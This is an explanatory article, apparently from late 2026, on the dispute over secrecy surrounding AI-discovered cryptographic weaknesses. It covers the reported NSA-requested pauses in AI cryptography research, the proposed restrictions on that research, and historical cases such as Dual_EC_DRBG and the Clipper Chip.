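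Rushing the migration helps least where equipment is hard to change. Goldberg told Help Net Security that this difficulty makes cars, utilities, satellites and consumer electronics among the most exposed. She suggests sending their traffic through a quantum-safe tunnel, a second layer of encryption between two newer machines. Cloudflare already offers one based on hybrid ML-KEM and has tested it with Cisco and Fortinet equipment, according to one of its Radar pages. A tunnel keeps the device's messages private in transit, but the device will still accept an update with a forged signature if an attacker finds another way to deliver it.

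## The dispute over secrecy and limits on AI cryptography research

Organizations that follow the December advice will spend years replacing cryptography that, as far as they can tell, still works, and nobody has shown them what is wrong with it. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government, which warned everyone else in general terms. The two companies' statement of December 5 left out their methods and what Anthropic calls the "exact discovery timelines".

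The companies have an obvious reason to hide the methods. They give no reason for hiding the dates, but a rival who knew them could estimate which models made the discoveries, how long the search took and what it would cost to repeat. The companies have also tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards meant to keep their models from helping with new attacks. These safeguards will be hard to design precisely, because a bank's engineer and a thief can both ask how much computation an attack on a given key needs, and the right answer is the same for both.

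### Ordinary disclosure, and why it fits badly here

Security researchers usually handle a flaw through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, and the two agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away. The maker writes a fix, customers install it, and the finder then publishes the details. Customers have to trust the maker's account for a few months at most, after which anyone can check the flaw and the fix. The deadline also discourages the maker from ignoring the report.

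This procedure had already run into difficulty in 2017, when a team led by Czech researchers found that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated RSA keys that were much too easy to factor. The team told Infineon in February and published in October. Estonia, which had put the chips in about 750,000 national identity cards, had to suspend the cards' certificates and switch them to elliptic curves. The flaw caused this disruption even though it was confined to one manufacturer's routine, RSA itself was sound, and the chips could already run another algorithm.

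No manufacturer can fix a weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic algorithm; the algorithm has to be replaced. Many organizations would need years to do that, and a 90-day deadline would pass before most of them had finished listing where they used the old one. Makers of browsers, chips, routers and payment terminals in dozens of countries all use the same few algorithms, so a secret shared with all of them would soon leak.

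Fixing a weakness can also reveal it. A software maker can include a fix in a routine update and explain it later, although attackers do compare versions to see what changed. But a public warning to stop using one algorithm would show attackers which one to study. Advice to move to post-quantum cryptography is safer because it covers RSA and every elliptic curve without singling any of them out. This is probably a large part of why the public got urgent advice with so little explanation.

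A hint that an algorithm is weak is also more useful than it used to be. A mathematician might have spent years looking for the reason, but a laboratory with a strong model can start using it to search for the weakness the same day.

By contrast, Anthropic published its lattice papers two weeks after giving them to outside reviewers, as Parker (2026) recounts in *Anthropic AI Finds a Flaw in Cryptography Designed to Withstand Quantum Computers*. Publishing carried little risk because no existing machine can run that attack. Neither company has announced a publication date for the withheld findings, which suggests that the companies or the government think somebody could use the methods, either now or after some improvement.

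### The pauses in research

The companies have also largely stopped looking for more weaknesses. Reuters reported on December 6 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The story, republished as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two anonymous sources. They said that Google's work practically stopped in November. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that the company had lost nearly two months to the pause, so it probably began not long after October 6. Reuters gives no month for OpenAI's pause.

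Parts of this were already public. According to Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, The Information reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from code-breaking mathematics, *The New York Times* then added that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, and Reuters was the first to report Google's pause. The *Times* story of December 3 also said that the NSA wanted the companies to confine any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. A "pause" may therefore mean that a few people continue the research under supervision.

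Anthropic published its lattice papers well into its reported pause, so the pause evidently didn't cover the release of finished work. If OpenAI reproduced Anthropic's elliptic-curve result in November, as unnamed sources told the *Times*, OpenAI was still doing this kind of research after Anthropic had stopped.

### A request or an order

The news organizations with their own sources, including Reuters and the *Times*, describe a request. VandeHei writes that the administration "asked" the companies to pause and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Other accounts use stronger verbs, such as "told" in Wheatley's headline *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (2026) and "directed" in Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026). Soghoian writes that the NSA has "already shut down" the research, but cites the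 Reuters report as the source. The stronger verbs are therefore weak evidence of an order.

Still, the companies may not have felt free to refuse. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that will soon need the same officials' goodwill for its next model has a strong reason to agree to their requests.

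The difference between an order and a request matters legally. An order needs legal authority, which a court can review, and Democracy Now! calls the NSA's authority here unclear. When a company agrees to a request, there may be nothing to challenge.

In its only public answer, on December 8, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was working with AI companies to protect them from foreign spies "actively targeting" their technology and people. In the sentences quoted in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the agency doesn't say whether it asked for a pause in cryptography research. It could have asked for one and still want other AI development to continue at full speed.

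### The rules the NSA is weighing

Reuters' two sources say the NSA has shared proposed rules with the AI companies. One rule would let the agency see any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking first. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported their findings promptly, so the rule would make a voluntary practice mandatory for them.

Another proposal would restrict the use of commercial AI models to find flaws in cryptography. The safeguards that the two companies are adding already do this in part. A strict limit would also block useful work. CIRG's reassuring estimate of the resources needed for the lattice attack and Stephen Weis's factoring result both relied on AI models, and a filter that blocked help with attacks might have prevented both. Democracy Now! reports that academic researchers would lose access to AI tools for encryption research, leaving the work to the NSA and people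 it approves.

The most unusual proposal would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. Companies often need clearances for staff who work on government projects, but Reuters notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. It normally grants them only to citizens, so American AI companies, which employ experts from all over the world, would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for Americans. One of the sources said that some foreign cryptographers could be barred from reading their own work if it were classified.

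Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intends these as formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has historically regulated the spread of American cryptography. A clearance rule would be the strictest US restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs. The new rules would apply to research into weaknesses in encryption software rather than to the software itself, as the 1990s controls did.

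### How much time secrecy buys

Publishing an attack would make it available to every criminal at once. Keeping it secret gives defenders time, because criminals would first have to steal or rediscover it. On a podcast broadcast on December 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that "who sees what when" was a decision for the government.

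That is an argument for limiting publication. The argument for stopping the research itself is that it would leave no new results to steal. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, and he points out that the AI companies police their own security.

Shafi Goldwasser accepts the argument for caution in disclosing discoveries but not the argument for slowing research. She is a cryptographer at MIT who won the 2012 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the theory of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) welcomes coordination between AI companies, security agencies and researchers, and thinks disclosure should leave time for countermeasures. But she argues that nobody can assume mathematics will stay within national borders or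 a handful of laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from finding the same things.

She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data, so she has a business interest in public confidence in cryptography. That interest doesn't affect her argument about adversaries, which depends on how quickly they could catch up. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. On that estimate, by about January a Chinese laboratory would have the ability Anthropic had in October. The figure is rough, and the companies made their discoveries with unreleased models, which may be further ahead than the ones outsiders compare. But even a lead twice as long would end before most organizations had done much to migrate. Chrome doesn't drop certificate issuers' P-256 keys until March, and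 Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own migrations only by the middle of 2027.

Supporters of a pause can reply that even a few months would help, because certificate issuers will spend the months before March replacing the keys that expose the most websites. They can also argue that others might not rediscover the method, whereas a thief would get all of it. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, expects the effort to fail because foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans couldn't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. He is right that a monopoly couldn't be permanent, but it wouldn't have to be for a short delay to work.

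A long pause would also hurt defenders, who need the same research. The NSA accepts P-384 for systems that can't yet use post-quantum algorithms. If P-256 has become weaker, the obvious next step is to test P-384 with the best models. A supervised team might be doing that now, but the sources say cryptographers and AI researchers are frustrated, and one source describes the leading American companies as virtually at a standstill.

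The companies' position is unclear. In their December 5 statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's point about adversaries approvingly, although both had reportedly paused the kind of research she wants to continue. The next day, Altman endorsed the government's control over such work. Perhaps the companies accept a temporary pause but don't want it to become a rule. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and independent experts say controls on research would harm national security.

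### Who should speak for the government

Giving the NSA a first look at new attacks is awkward because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. It could use a weakness against foreign targets for as long as the weakness stayed secret. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) gives two historical reasons for distrust. One is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 and for which government agencies would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan.

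Castro's other example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardized under the NSA's influence. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step, it multiplied Q by a secret number s and released most of the result as random output, then multiplied P by s to get its next secret number. Anyone who chose the points so that P = dQ and kept d could multiply the output sQ by d to get sP, which gives the next secret number, and so predict all later output. After the Snowden revelations of 2013, NIST withdrew the standard.

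The NSA also has to protect American military systems, some of which still use the older algorithms. According to VandeHei, it issued its December warning sooner than the companies expected. An agency that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would have had strong reason to say nothing.

Soghoian wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government on the subject. NIST has issued only one statement and doesn't link to it from its home page or news pages. The most useful technical information has come from the NSA, which much of the field regards as a malicious actor. Soghoian also wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. As he understands it, those who know are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to the most important event of their careers if they speak out.

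Each proposal has a drawback. NIST's record is flawed because it approved Dual_EC_DRBG, and changing the speaker would achieve little if officials still refused to say what is weak. Briefings make leaks more likely. The title of Anthropic's lattice paper got out early through someone who had been briefed. That leak was harmless, but an attacker might learn where to start from a similar leak about the withheld findings.

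The government could let a briefed group publish its judgment without disclosing the method, much as CIRG assessed the lattice attack, although those papers were already public. The group might say how many bits of security an affected algorithm has lost, or only whether an attack would cost millions of dollars or trillions. Even that would give attackers some idea of whether the search was worthwhile. But they already know that at least two companies have found something, and a hospital deciding whether to replace its equipment this year or in 2030 has much less information to use.
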